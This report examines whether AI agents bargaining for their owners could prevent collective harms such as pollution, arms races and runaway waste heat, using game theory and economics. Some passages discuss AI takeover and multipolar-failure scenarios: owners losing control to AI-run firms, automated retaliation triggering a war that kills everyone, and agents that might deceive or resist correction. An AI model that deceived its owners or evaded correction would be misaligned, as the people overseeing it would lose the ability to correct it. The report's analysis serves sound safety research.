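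*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal et al., 2025) describes a situation closer to this report's question. After an earthquake, AI agents for a humanitarian charity, two governments and a logistics company negotiate over airspace, routes and medical supplies. All four organizations want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens helped first, and the company wants to keep its costs down. The scenario is hypothetical, and none of the experiments gave agents both such separate loyalties and the power to make a binding agreement.

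## Could AI negotiators strike the bargains that people fail to strike?

Each of the ten owners around the lake would be 20 better off if nobody expanded, so they have good reason to make a deal. People often fail to make such deals because negotiating takes time, lawyers and trust. AI agents could do much of this work in little time and for almost no money, but some obstacles come from what the parties know, want or can promise, and these would remain even if negotiating were effortless.

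### A factory and a laundry

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people who can bargain without cost will resolve an externality themselves. Suppose a factory gains 10 by dumping waste into a river, and a laundry downstream loses 30. If the law allows dumping, the laundry can pay the factory 20 to stop. The factory then gains 20 instead of 10, and the laundry loses 20 instead of 30. If the law gives the laundry a right to clean water, the factory would have to pay at least 30 for permission to dump, which is more than the 10 it would gain. The river stays clean either way, but the laundry has to pay for it only if the law allows dumping.

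If dumping were worth 40 to the factory, it would continue under either law. Coase claims that the parties will take the full damage into account, so a harmful activity will stop if it does more damage than it is worth.

Coase knew that real bargaining is costly. Economists call the costs of reaching and enforcing a deal transaction costs, and AI could lower several of them:

- **Finding partners.** An agent could identify everyone downstream of a factory and contact their agents.
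- **Drafting.** It could compare thousands of possible terms and write a contract for a dispute too small to justify hiring a lawyer.
- **Forecasting.** It could estimate what each version of the deal would do to the river, leaving fewer facts to argue about.
- **Checking compliance.** It could watch sensors and accounts, and release a payment only when the other side had kept its word.

Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, claims that AI is already "collapsing" the costs of finding people to work with, negotiating with them and enforcing agreements. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, also expect AI agents acting for people to greatly reduce transaction costs.

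Copyright shows how much these costs can matter. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies, including one with News Corp reportedly worth over $250 million. An individual illustrator has too little at stake to pay for such a negotiation, but an AI agent might handle it for her for pennies. Jurcys and Fenwick also expect such agents to cause new problems by miscoordinating, fighting or colluding, and they want human institutions to supervise the agents.

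### An agent for everyone

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) imagines a whole society of such agents. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In his scenario, everyone has an agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. If your child has asthma, your agent asks a high price for letting diesel trucks into your street. A delivery truck's agent then works out whether to pay you and your neighbours or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, all the agents drop their prices to clear the road.

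When a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price. Governments or charities could provide basic agents for people who can't afford them. Such agents would help the 90 people around the lake who own no company. Each of them loses only 0.3 when a company expands, but together they lose 27, while the owner gains 10. They could pay her about 0.12 each not to expand, but without agents nobody would bother to organise the deal.

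Several readers raised objections on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay. One worried that people with more powerful agents could cheat the payment system and bribe whoever enforced it. Another thought that some transaction costs are useful because they show who is serious. When AI makes it very easy to send tailored job applications, for example, employers find it harder to pick the right person. A third expected new bottlenecks as bargaining increased, and doubted that suppliers would find it worthwhile to haggle with every customer. *Coasean Compression*, an essay on markets in general, adds that some kinds of value are hard to write into contracts, so large markets organise around the kinds that are easier to write down.

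An experiment by Imas and Krishnan suggests that easy communication isn't enough for today's agents to trade well. Each agent started with one good and wanted another. Barter worked in very small groups, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the trades succeeded. A central planner helped slightly, and letting the agents issue IOUs didn't help much. The agents never began using the IOUs as money, although they said in conversation that this would be sensible. When the researchers added an exchange with bids and offers, every trade succeeded. More capable agents might have invented the exchange themselves, but this was a very easy test, with no pollution and nothing to gain from cheating.

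Krier accepts that his system can't put a price on catastrophe. Nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a pathogen, and he thinks the state should forbid anything that lets one actor threaten civilisation. In a multipolar failure, nobody intends the catastrophe, so bargaining could still help prevent it. But Krier also relies on the state to enforce the agents' contracts, and the deals that matter most for human survival may be between governments, which have no state above them to enforce an agreement.

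### What each side hides

So far, the example has assumed that the factory and the laundry each know how much the other stands to lose. In practice, the factory has a reason to exaggerate how much it would lose by stopping, and the laundry has a reason to play down the damage so that it pays less.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can fully overcome this. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know their own valuation but only the range of the other's. The valuations are independent, and the ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a trade is worth making. Then no procedure can satisfy all of these conditions when both sides act in their own interests:

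1. Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
2. No outsider adds money.
3. Trade happens whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does.

For example, suppose the factory's gain from dumping and the laundry's loss could each be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The laundry writes down the most it will pay to stop the dumping, and the factory writes down the least it will accept. If the laundry's figure is at least as high as the factory's, the laundry pays the midpoint and the factory stops. Suppose the laundry loses 60 from the dumping and the factory gains 40, so stopping would save 20 overall. In the standard equilibrium of this game, the laundry offers about 48 and the factory asks for about 52, so they make no deal and the dumping continues.

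They reach a deal only if the loss exceeds the gain by at least 25, so they miss about 44 per cent of the deals worth making. The missed deals are the less valuable ones, so the parties still capture 84 per cent of the possible savings. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure does better on average in this case. AI negotiators would run into the same limit even if they exchanged a million offers a second, because each of them serves its owner by misstating what a deal is worth to that owner.

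The result also casts doubt on Krier's proposal for dealing with homeowners who demand absurd sums to accept a new building. The homeowners would form a club and each privately enter the least they would accept, and software would use the entries to make a single offer with the same price for everyone. Krier claims that homeowners would then do best by answering honestly. Suppose three homeowners would accept 10, 20 and 30, and the club asks for 30 each. The third homeowner does better by entering 35, as long as the developer is willing to pay 105 in total. Fixing the price in advance at 25 would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but the third homeowner would refuse, and the project would fail even though the developer would have paid 75 and the homeowners' minimums total only 60. Krier would also charge people a fee based on the price they claim, which discourages exaggeration but penalises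 anyone whose objection really is that strong.

AI might help more by revealing the truth than by haggling. An AI auditor could read the factory's accounts and report how much dumping is worth to it. But information is hard to take back once shared. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that parties can't credibly promise not to exploit what they learn, and that legal tools such as non-disclosure agreements are expensive and imperfect. The auditor would have to report only a fair price and delete everything else, and both sides would have to be confident that it had done so.

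The theorem applies only when the parties are unsure whether a deal is worthwhile, so it is less discouraging for deals to prevent human extinction. If everyone knows that stopping would cost the factory at most 100 and save the laundry at least 1,000, both gain at a price of 500. Hidden information is a bigger obstacle while the danger is still in doubt, which is also when a deal would be easiest to carry out.

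### Staying out of the deal

With more than two parties, some may prefer to let the others make the deal without them. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (2000), Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson argued that a truly voluntary agreement has two stages. People first decide whether to take part, and then the participants bargain with each other. Even if the bargaining is perfect, it can't bind anyone who chose not to take part.

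At the lake, an owner who agrees not to expand gives up 10 and saves every owner 3. If three owners hold back, each saves 9 but gives up 10, so the agreement isn't worth making. With four, each saves 12. The four members end at −18 instead of the −20 they would get without a deal, while the six outsiders keep expanding and end at −8. No member wants to leave, because the remaining three would abandon the agreement and everyone would return to −20. But an outsider who joined would fall from −8 to −15, so the deal stops at four members and six expansions still damage the lake.

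Even four owners may not join. Suppose they must decide without knowing who else will join, and all are equally likely to join. In equilibrium, each has about a 14 per cent chance of joining, and four or more join only about 4 per cent of the time.

The owners could try a treaty that takes effect only if all ten sign, but the threat behind it isn't credible. The threat is that a single refusal will leave everyone at −20. If nine have signed and the tenth refuses, though, the nine can go ahead without her and end at −3 instead. She expects them to do that, which leaves her with 7, so she refuses. Dixit and Olson concluded that coercion may sometimes be necessary and justified. Agreement is easier to sustain in the survival game, where it can be self-enforcing if everyone knows the fatal number.

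Agreements also have to last. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace their workers with AI. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which lowers every firm's revenue, but the firm that dismissed them keeps all the savings. In one illustration, automating a task saves a firm 70 per cent of the wage and costs the industry 35 per cent of that wage in lost sales. If each further task is harder to automate than the last, two firms will automate 1.5 times as much as would maximise their joint profits, and ten firms will automate 1.9 times as much.

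All the firms in the model can foresee this. They could promise to automate less, but each would gain by breaking its promise whatever the others did, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement would be self-enforcing. They recommend a tax on automation. Coase assumed that courts would enforce the contract, so their argument doesn't refute him, but it does show why honest forecasts and free communication can't replace enforcement.

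### Promises about the future

James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational governments ever fight. War destroys things, so some division of whatever they are fighting over should leave both better off than a war would. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 a year for ten years, or 1,000 in total. Country A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 50. A can therefore expect 550 from a war and B 350. Both would prefer any peaceful split that gives A between 550 and 650.

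Fearon thought two obstacles could best explain why governments might fight anyway. One is that each government has private information about its strength and a reason to bluff about it. The other is that a government may be unable to commit to keeping a deal.

Suppose both countries know that A will be much stronger after the first year, with a 90 per cent chance of winning a war. The territory's remaining value will then be 900, and A could expect 760 by fighting for it. A will therefore insist on at least 760 to keep the peace, leaving B no more than 140. Even if A gives B the entire first year's income, B ends up with only 240, compared with 350 from attacking immediately, so B attacks. A would gladly promise to demand less later, but B has no reason to believe it.

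AI could make this worse by shifting power quickly. A government that expects its rival to have far better AI in two years is in B's position, and an accurate forecast from its own AI would strengthen the case for acting now. Krier acknowledges a similar problem within countries, where rulers can't bind themselves not to abuse their power later. He hopes that public records and automated audits would discourage them from breaking their word.

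### Tougher than the owner

An owner may also gain by making her agent less willing to compromise than she is. Suppose two owners have to divide 100, and each sets a minimum share for her agent to accept. If the minimums add up to 100 or less, each owner gets her minimum and the agents split the rest equally. If they add up to more, there is no deal and both owners get nothing.

If both owners set their minimums at 0, each gets 50. If one sets hers at 80 while the other leaves his at 0, she gets 90 and he gets 10. If both set 80, they get nothing. When 0 and 80 are the only options and neither owner knows the other's choice, in one equilibrium each sets 80 with a probability of 80 per cent. They then fail to agree 64 per cent of the time and average 18 each, instead of the 50 each would get if both set 0.

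This is called strategic delegation. The agents are loyal and follow their instructions exactly. An agent could call its owner before the talks collapse, and she would probably tell it to accept less. But if the other side knows she will answer, her high minimum no longer gives her leverage. So she has a reason to make herself unreachable, much like the boards that cancelled their meetings with the AI chief executive in Critch's story.

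*AI Mediators* (2026) treats the design of an agent as a strategic choice of this kind. It argues that a mediator should influence how owners design their agents, to make the results fairer and more efficient for society. A mediator that could rule out minimums above 50 would solve this example, but each owner would have to accept the mediator and believe that the other had obeyed.

### Agents that read each other's code

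People find it hard to prove what they will do later, but this might be easier for software. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't, and could use them in anything from lawsuits to diplomacy between national AI projects. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) develops contracts whose terms AI agents negotiate and carry out themselves, and warns that agents without credible commitments may have an incentive to deceive.

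Moshe Tennenholtz worked out one possibility in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Take the version of the lake with two owners, in which AI has raised the gain from an expansion to 16. Their choices form a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −15, B: 1 |
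| **A expands** | A: 1, B: −15 | A: −14, B: −14 |

Both therefore expand and get −14. Suppose instead that each owner submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, expand." The programs match, so both hold back and both owners get 0. An owner who submits anything else faces an opponent that expands, and gets at most −14. Neither gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the owners play only once and no court enforces an agreement.

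The program is fragile, because a single extra space would make two otherwise cooperative programs fight. Later researchers found more robust versions. One version cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and does the same. Two such programs cooperate even if different people wrote them differently.

A similar program could solve the problem of the ten-owner treaty. If it holds back only when all ten owners run it, the threat to abandon the deal becomes credible because nobody can reconsider. But an owner can get around this by committing first. If the tenth owner publishes a program that always expands, and does so before the others have submitted theirs, they do best to write programs that go ahead with the treaty without her, and she ends at 7 again. If several owners race to commit first, they may all end up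 bound to expand.

Program equilibrium also requires a great deal of verification. Each side must know that the program it reads is the one that will run, that this program controls every factory or weapon that matters, and that the owner can't overrule it or run another AI in secret. Each side must also be able to predict what the program will do. Predicting how a neural network will behave in a new situation is difficult, even though comparing two copies number by number is easy. An agreement between AIs to allow this kind of monitoring wouldn't guarantee that they could provide it.

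### Making failure less costly

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to limit the damage when negotiations fail. Owners jointly change their agents' instructions so that every owner does at least as well as under the original instructions, however the agents would have played. The owners can do this without predicting whether the agents will reach a deal.

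If the owners are still dividing 100, but two tough agents who meet now start a fight in which each owner loses 100, fear of the fight makes toughness rarer. In equilibrium, each agent is tough about 27 per cent of the time, the agents fight in about 7 per cent of negotiations, and each owner averages 39.

Replacing the fight with something harmless, such as a simulated battle after which both owners go home with nothing, makes the owners worse off if the agents know about it. Each agent will then be tough 80 per cent of the time, and the owners' average will fall to 18. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose having the agents bargain exactly as if the fight were real, and then carry out the harmless substitute. The agents are tough just as often as before, but their failures do no damage, so each owner's average rises to about 46.

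Each owner has to verify that the other's agent has received the new instructions, will honour the outcome of the simulated battle, and hasn't become more aggressive. This may be easier than program equilibrium because the owners don't have to agree in advance on how to divide the 100. Simulated battles would be valuable if rivals threatened each other with weapons that could kill everyone. They would help less at the lake, where the damage comes from ordinary production and not from a threat that a simulation could replace.

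### The flash war

Vanessa Kosoy's suggestion that aligned AIs could design cooperative ones works well in the two-owner game. Suppose an AI that always expands considers adopting Tennenholtz's program. If its rival still always expands, both get −14, as before. If the rival has adopted the same program, both get 0. Even a small chance that the rival has done so therefore makes the switch worthwhile, as Kosoy argued.

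Her argument is weaker when the AIs have to divide something. An AI that rewrites itself to be tougher may gain a larger share, so redesign could make agreement harder. Her argument also depends on whether the AIs make dangerous commitments before anyone has redesigned them.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes a story about such commitments. Two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each arranges to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. One day a system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. The machines retaliate automatically in one version of the story, while in the other, human officers retaliate because their governments have publicly ordered them to. Critch thinks better detectors would make the accident less likely, but he also blames the practice of deterring threats with threats.

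The version a commenter put to Shulman is a harder test for Kosoy's argument because no AI malfunctions. Overrated AIs recommend hair-trigger commitments in good faith, and their leaders agree. Each AI is trying to help its owner, so each would be willing to design a more cooperative successor. But an AI that overestimates its bargaining skill has no reason to think it needs one.

Shulman added that bargaining might still end in mutual destruction. But he expected AIs trusted with nuclear weapons to be passable forecasters, so they should have been giving calibrated forecasts, and the destruction shouldn't come as much of a surprise. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 5 per cent chance, about 5 per cent of them happen.

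The commenter pointed out that governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before, so they might misjudge their AIs too. If leaders did judge their AIs correctly, it might be because researchers had already built realistic test environments and tools for seeing how AIs reason about each other. That would be research on cooperation, which Kosoy hoped to leave to the AIs. Even leaders who kept the power to overrule their AIs might not use it once a war had begun, because they would think the AIs were better at fighting it.

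Leaders could rely on an AI with a long record of accurate forecasts in similar disputes. But no AI can have such a record for nuclear wars, so leaders would have to judge its calibration from smaller conflicts. A calibrated forecast also doesn't stop owners from knowingly risking a fight. Suppose that in the bargaining game, each owner loses 1,000 in a fight instead of 100. Each is then tough only about 4 per cent of the time, and they fight about once in 700 negotiations. Even if their AIs told them this in advance, neither owner would want to act differently. Two governments that took this risk once a year might go centuries without a war, but AIs that took it every hour would probably start one within weeks.

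Shulman also thought that smart aligned AIs could do the technical research on cooperation themselves, and that the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the humans developing AI. Kosoy's shortcut is least reliable in that early period, when leaders may already trust AIs that are still poor forecasters.

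## Would owners who protect the environment be outcompeted?

Some owners may protect the air without waiting for a deal, but they will have to pay for it while less careful owners put the same money into growth. Critch thinks this difference eventually determines who controls the economy. His selection argument is that organisations with no plan for their resources except to "acquire more resources" tend to displace those that also want something else, such as "humans having good relationships with their children". If owners who spend on people grow slightly more slowly every year, nearly everything will eventually belong to owners who don't, and the people willing to pay for a habitable planet will no longer have the money.

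### A subculture that rivals copy

In Critch's example, two societies, A and B, have AI advanced enough to transform their economies, and both want to preserve human values. A subculture develops in A that cares more about efficient business than about people. The change is too subtle for the leaders of A and B to meet about it. The subculture comes to dominate public debate in A, and its fully automated companies make A more productive than B. By the time A threatens B, A's leaders can no longer restrain the subculture, so B lets a similar one develop. People who don't put human survival first gain power in both societies, until they too lose control of their own existence, perhaps willingly or through carelessness.

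Critch specifies that the subculture's technology is aligned with its members, so Christiano's objection to the automated chief executive example, that the AIs were misaligned, does not apply here. But this example requires owners who care unusually little about staying alive.

Christiano asked why people in the subculture, who want power for its own sake, would beat people who care about human flourishing, since both groups can invest their money to gain influence later. Critch answered that when B's people invest for influence, they will often find it easiest to buy into the subculture's companies or copy them, which spreads those companies further. Christiano replied that this assumes the companies were already better at gaining influence, which is what he had asked Critch to explain.

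The size of the subculture's advantage matters a great deal. Suppose it starts with 1 per cent of the two societies' combined wealth. If its wealth grows twice as fast as everyone else's, it will own half of the total once the others' wealth has grown 99-fold. If its only advantage is that it saves 99 per cent of its income while everyone else saves 95 per cent, the others' wealth would have to grow about 10⁴⁷-fold first. Thrift alone is far too slow, so Critch's argument works only if the subculture is much more productive than its rivals, in a way they can't copy without giving up their own aims.

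### Ninety-five per cent against ninety-nine

Christiano made a similar calculation for a single owner. He wrote that if the average savings rate is 99 per cent and his own is 95 per cent, his share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

The loss is smaller if wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income that its owner saves. Suppose one small owner saves a fraction *s*, everyone else saves *S*, and the economy grows by a factor of *G*. The owner then keeps this fraction of the original share:

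*G*^(*s*/*S* − 1).

With Christiano's numbers, this is 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 69 per cent. The result is closer to his if people spend from their total wealth instead of their income. An owner who spends 5 per cent of their wealth each time the economy doubles, while the others spend 1 per cent, keeps about 58 per cent.

The outcome is much worse for owners who save much less than everyone else:

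| Owner's savings rate (others save 99%) | Share kept after 100-fold growth | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth | Owner's wealth after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 95% | 91% | 9,100 times the original |
| 95% | 83% | 69% | 6,900 times |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 4,300 times |
| 75% | 33% | 11% | 1,100 times |
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 100 times |
| 25% | 3% | 0.1% | 10 times |

Christiano put the world's current savings rate at about 25 per cent. An owner who kept to that rate would lose almost all their influence but still end up ten times richer. They could easily buy food, but they couldn't stop the owners of the other 99.9 per cent from ruining the air.

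In the table, the cost of looking after people grows with the owner's income. If the annual cost instead stayed fixed at 4 per cent of the owner's initial income, the owner would fall about 4 per cent behind the others and no further, however large the economy became. Christiano expected something like this. He thought society B could give everyone a rapidly rising quality of life for a small fraction of what it owned at the start.

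The model leaves out several things that could matter more than savings rates. Taxes usually transfer wealth from high savers to low savers, and Christiano estimated that they transfer far more than low savers would lose by saving less. War and expropriation can take even more. He thought that if competition over savings did cause harm, the most obvious ways would be a war between blocs with different savings rates or a race into space where property rights were insecure.

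The model also gives every owner the same return on investment. A company that automates first may earn more on each pound it invests and use the profits to extend its lead. An owner whose returns were 10% higher than everyone else's, and who saved just as much, would have 2.5 times their original share after 10,000-fold growth.

### Saving now and spending later

Shulman had argued years earlier that preserving human values would bring little competitive disadvantage, even over cosmic time. He imagined two civilisations spreading through space with robotic probes that copy themselves. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible, while the other civilisation wants to fill the universe with happy lives. The second civilisation can copy the Locusts' strategy until its probes reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then start to use its resources to create happy lives.

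Until then, its only disadvantage is that each probe has to carry instructions for what to do at the end. Shulman guessed that this might slow the probes by one part in a trillion, which would leave them a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years. The gap can't grow forever, because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach. The economist Robin Hanson replied that the plan required a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman thought it would be easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human with that much patience.

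Carlsmith is less sure that the Locusts would gain so little. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, from July 2025, he supposes that they might burn an entire galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster to the next one. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy would refuse. The sides in an arms race can try to negotiate because they would all prefer smaller arsenals, but beings that enjoy burning galaxies have no such reason to negotiate. He also lists the need to protect frail biological humans as a vulnerability that other competitors may not share.

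This need is a problem for Shulman's argument on Earth, because people need breathable air throughout the race, while a civilisation can wait a billion years to create happy lives. Humans might die out during a long race even if the instructions to care about them survived.

*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) takes a more hopeful view of competition, arguing that human values evolved through a harsh struggle for survival. Competition among AIs might therefore also produce values that people would recognise, such as loyalty and curiosity. But AIs don't need air, so they could evolve these values on a planet where no human could live.

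### Groups that all want the same thing

The subculture's advantage might come from merging. In a 2008 mailing-list post, *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai compared two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they lose some deals because each side hides information. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but find it harder to make everyone in the larger company work towards its goals. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to AIs, because two AIs could create a new one to replace them both.

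Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applied the idea to whole economies. Companies stop growing partly because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Ten employees form 45 pairs that might disagree, and 100 form 4,950. If every worker were an AI that was intent-aligned with the chief executive, almost all the costs of conflicting values would disappear, and companies could grow much larger. Dai thought some countries might put all their productive resources under a single AI, perhaps aligned with a supreme leader, and outcompete countries that refused.

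Critch expected the parts of each society that maximise production to cooperate so well that they overwhelm the societies they came from, and he considered this an important part of the production web. Christiano asked for a concrete example. If the United States and China both have companies that make widgets, he argued, an American company that shared its methods freely with Chinese ones would lose money, so competition would eliminate it. Critch replied that highly automated companies are better at negotiating, so two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both benefited. That seems right, but companies that care about people could make the same deal.

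Dai's argument also doesn't favour groups that are indifferent to human survival, because a group can be united by loyalty to a human, who needs air. Mergers could even help, because the lake is safe if one person owns all ten companies. A world run by one or two owners might be a dictatorship, but it would have less of a commons problem than Critch's crowded economy. The most dangerous period might be before the mergers are complete, when a country that expected a rival to take it over would have a reason to attack first.

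### The heat of a growing economy

Christiano considered whether a hospitable environment could become very expensive relative to the world's output, but he didn't find any version of this plausible. Waste heat is one version to take seriously. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever they use it for. Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate what happens to a planet whose energy use keeps growing exponentially in *Waste Heat and Habitability*.

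People now use about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. Spread over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres, this comes to

20 trillion watts ÷ 510 trillion m² ≈ 0.04 watts per square metre.

Waste heat hardly matters today compared with the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air, which have a warming effect of about 2.7 watts per square metre. If energy use rose a hundredfold, and the extra energy came from sources such as nuclear power, waste heat would reach about 4 watts per square metre, close to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. This would happen even if the power stations emitted no carbon dioxide.

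Balbi and Lingam convert waste heat into warming with a simple energy balance. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, and its average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. If waste heat adds *Q* watts per square metre, the planet warms by

288 × [(1 + *Q*/238)^¼ − 1] degrees.

How long this takes depends on how fast energy use grows. It has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution, but an automated economy might grow much faster.

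| Energy use compared with today | Waste heat (watts per m²) | Warming | Time at 2% growth a year | Time if energy use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4 | 1.2 °C | 233 years | 6.6 years |
| 500 times | 20 | 6 °C | 314 years | 9 years |
| 4,300 times | 172 | 42 °C | 422 years | 12 years |
| 10,000 times | 400 | 80 °C | 465 years | 13 years |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid warming of about 6 degrees could make biodiversity collapse worldwide. At about 42 degrees of warming, the Earth could start losing its water to space. They think their formula is more likely to underestimate the warming than to overestimate it, because it leaves out changes that the heat would cause in the atmosphere.

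The bottom row of the table has the same 10,000-fold growth as Christiano's calculation. If energy use grew in proportion to the economy and the energy came from non-solar sources on Earth, the planet would become far too hot for people long before the saver's share fell to 69 per cent. Output can grow faster than energy use, but to limit warming to 6 degrees, the economy would have to produce 20 times as much per unit of energy as it does now. After that, efficiency would have to keep improving for as long as the economy kept growing.

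Solar power would add less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's model, it adds at best about 30 per cent as much heat as other sources for the same amount of energy. But even perfect panels covering the entire planet would supply only about 8,500 times current energy use and would warm the planet by about 27 degrees. Wind and tidal power may add no heat directly, though Balbi and Lingam leave open whether they could meet such a large demand.

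The physics of waste heat is far more certain than the growth rates. The world has never come close to doubling its energy use every year, and AIs might not make this possible. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, people would have centuries to respond. But in Critch's fastest story, factories that build more factories spread across the Earth, and waste heat from that kind of economy would become dangerous within years.

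### Caps, sunshades and factories in space

Balbi and Lingam describe three possible futures for a civilisation with growing energy use. It can keep increasing its energy use on its planet and die out, stop increasing it, or move its industry into space. They also mention cooling the planet with reflective particles in the air or sunshades in space.

A sunshade would only delay the warming. Offsetting a hundredfold rise in energy use would mean blocking about 1.7 per cent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, which might be tolerable. But the amount blocked would have to double each time energy use doubled, and at about 6,000 times today's use, the shade would have to block all sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level less than six years after the hundredfold mark, and the loss of sunlight would harm crops and reduce solar power much sooner.

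A cap on energy use would work only if it covered nearly everyone. Suppose the owners of half the world's industry froze their energy use today, while the other half doubled theirs every year. The world would still reach a hundred times its current use, only one year later than if everyone had doubled theirs. By then, the owners who froze their use would account for about 0.5 per cent of the world's energy use and would have lost nearly all their influence.

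Owners could eventually move industry into space and build anywhere in the solar system. They would then lose very little by leaving the Earth alone, because it intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. This supports Christiano and Shulman's view that protecting the environment would require only a small sacrifice in the long run.

Owners who protect the environment by building in space could fall behind while they wait. Suppose it takes three years longer to build factories in space than on Earth. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, an owner who waits will fall about 6 per cent behind owners who build on Earth. If it doubles every year, the owner who waits will end up an eighth of their size. The owner who waits bears the whole loss, even though everyone benefits from a cooler planet.

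If everyone waited, nobody would fall behind, but some people would still lose more than others. People with illnesses that a richer economy could have cured might die before the space factories opened. Countries that use little energy today would have reason to reject a cap based on current use, because it would give most of the allowance to countries that are already rich. An AI could calculate these losses for its owner and suggest compensation, but someone would still have to agree to pay it.

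### A small cost or a long delay

Owners also face the alignment tax, which is the burden of keeping their AIs aligned and overseen. It includes the time that Critch's boards spent in meetings with their AI chief executives. Carlsmith distinguishes the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue the right values from the disadvantage of having those values. An owner with a perfectly obedient AI would face no alignment tax, but would still fall behind competitors while waiting for factories in space.

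Dai's idea about merging suggests a less obvious alignment tax. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he argues that an AI that people can shut down or change seemingly can't merge with one that people can't correct in the same way. If merging is a large advantage, owners who insist on an off switch will have to give up that advantage.

People disagree about whether careful owners can afford these costs partly because they have different kinds of cost in mind. Someone who saves 95 per cent while everyone else saves 99 pays a small cost continuously. Someone who spends a year testing an AI before using it pays once, in lost time. If everyone's wealth doubles every *d* years, an owner who starts *D* years late has

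2^(−*D*/*d*)

times as much as an otherwise identical rival. If wealth doubles every year, a three-month delay leaves the owner with 84 per cent of the rival's wealth, and a one-year delay with half. At 2 per cent growth, wealth takes 35 years to double, and a one-year delay costs only 2 per cent.

If the economy doubles every year, a single delay of about six months therefore sets an owner back as much as saving 95 per cent instead of 99 while the economy grows 10,000-fold. Christiano can be right that human values take very few ongoing resources to satisfy, even if Critch is right that companies won't wait for a meeting.

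An owner who falls to half a rival's size will stay at half and keep getting richer if property is secure and both then grow at the same rate. But the delay becomes decisive if the rival can use its lead to seize the owner's property or make the planet uninhabitable.

An owner who is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still be in front. That is why Shulman could expect the leading powers to accept a heavy alignment tax and stay ahead of smaller rivals. But an owner whose lead is only a few weeks would fall behind by doing the same, and races between laboratories tend to keep leads short.

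If careful owners can't keep up, somebody will have to restrain the others. Discussing Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, Dai wrote that if the assumption failed, it would make more sense to try to coordinate governments to stop unaligned AIs from arising, or to gain enough of a lead to stop them without others' help. Carlsmith describes limiting competition as the classic answer when good values are at a disadvantage. To prevent overheating, the limits would have to take effect while most industry was still on Earth, and that period could last only a few years if the economy doubled every year.

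## Would governments and developers stop racing once warned?

According to the sufficiency argument, owners will stop a dangerous race once their AIs tell them how it will end. No government or company is known to have received such a warning from an AI it trusted, so the evidence on how owners would react is indirect. It includes a mathematical model of when racing is advantageous despite the danger, and the history of when governments have shown restraint over nuclear weapons and pollution. The events of 2026 are more direct evidence, because the heads of leading AI companies warned the public about their own technology and then had to decide whether to keep building it.

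### Trading safety for speed

Shulman expects a few great powers to pull back from a fatal race, but he also co-wrote a paper with a model in which the racers often don't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

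Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if enmity is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

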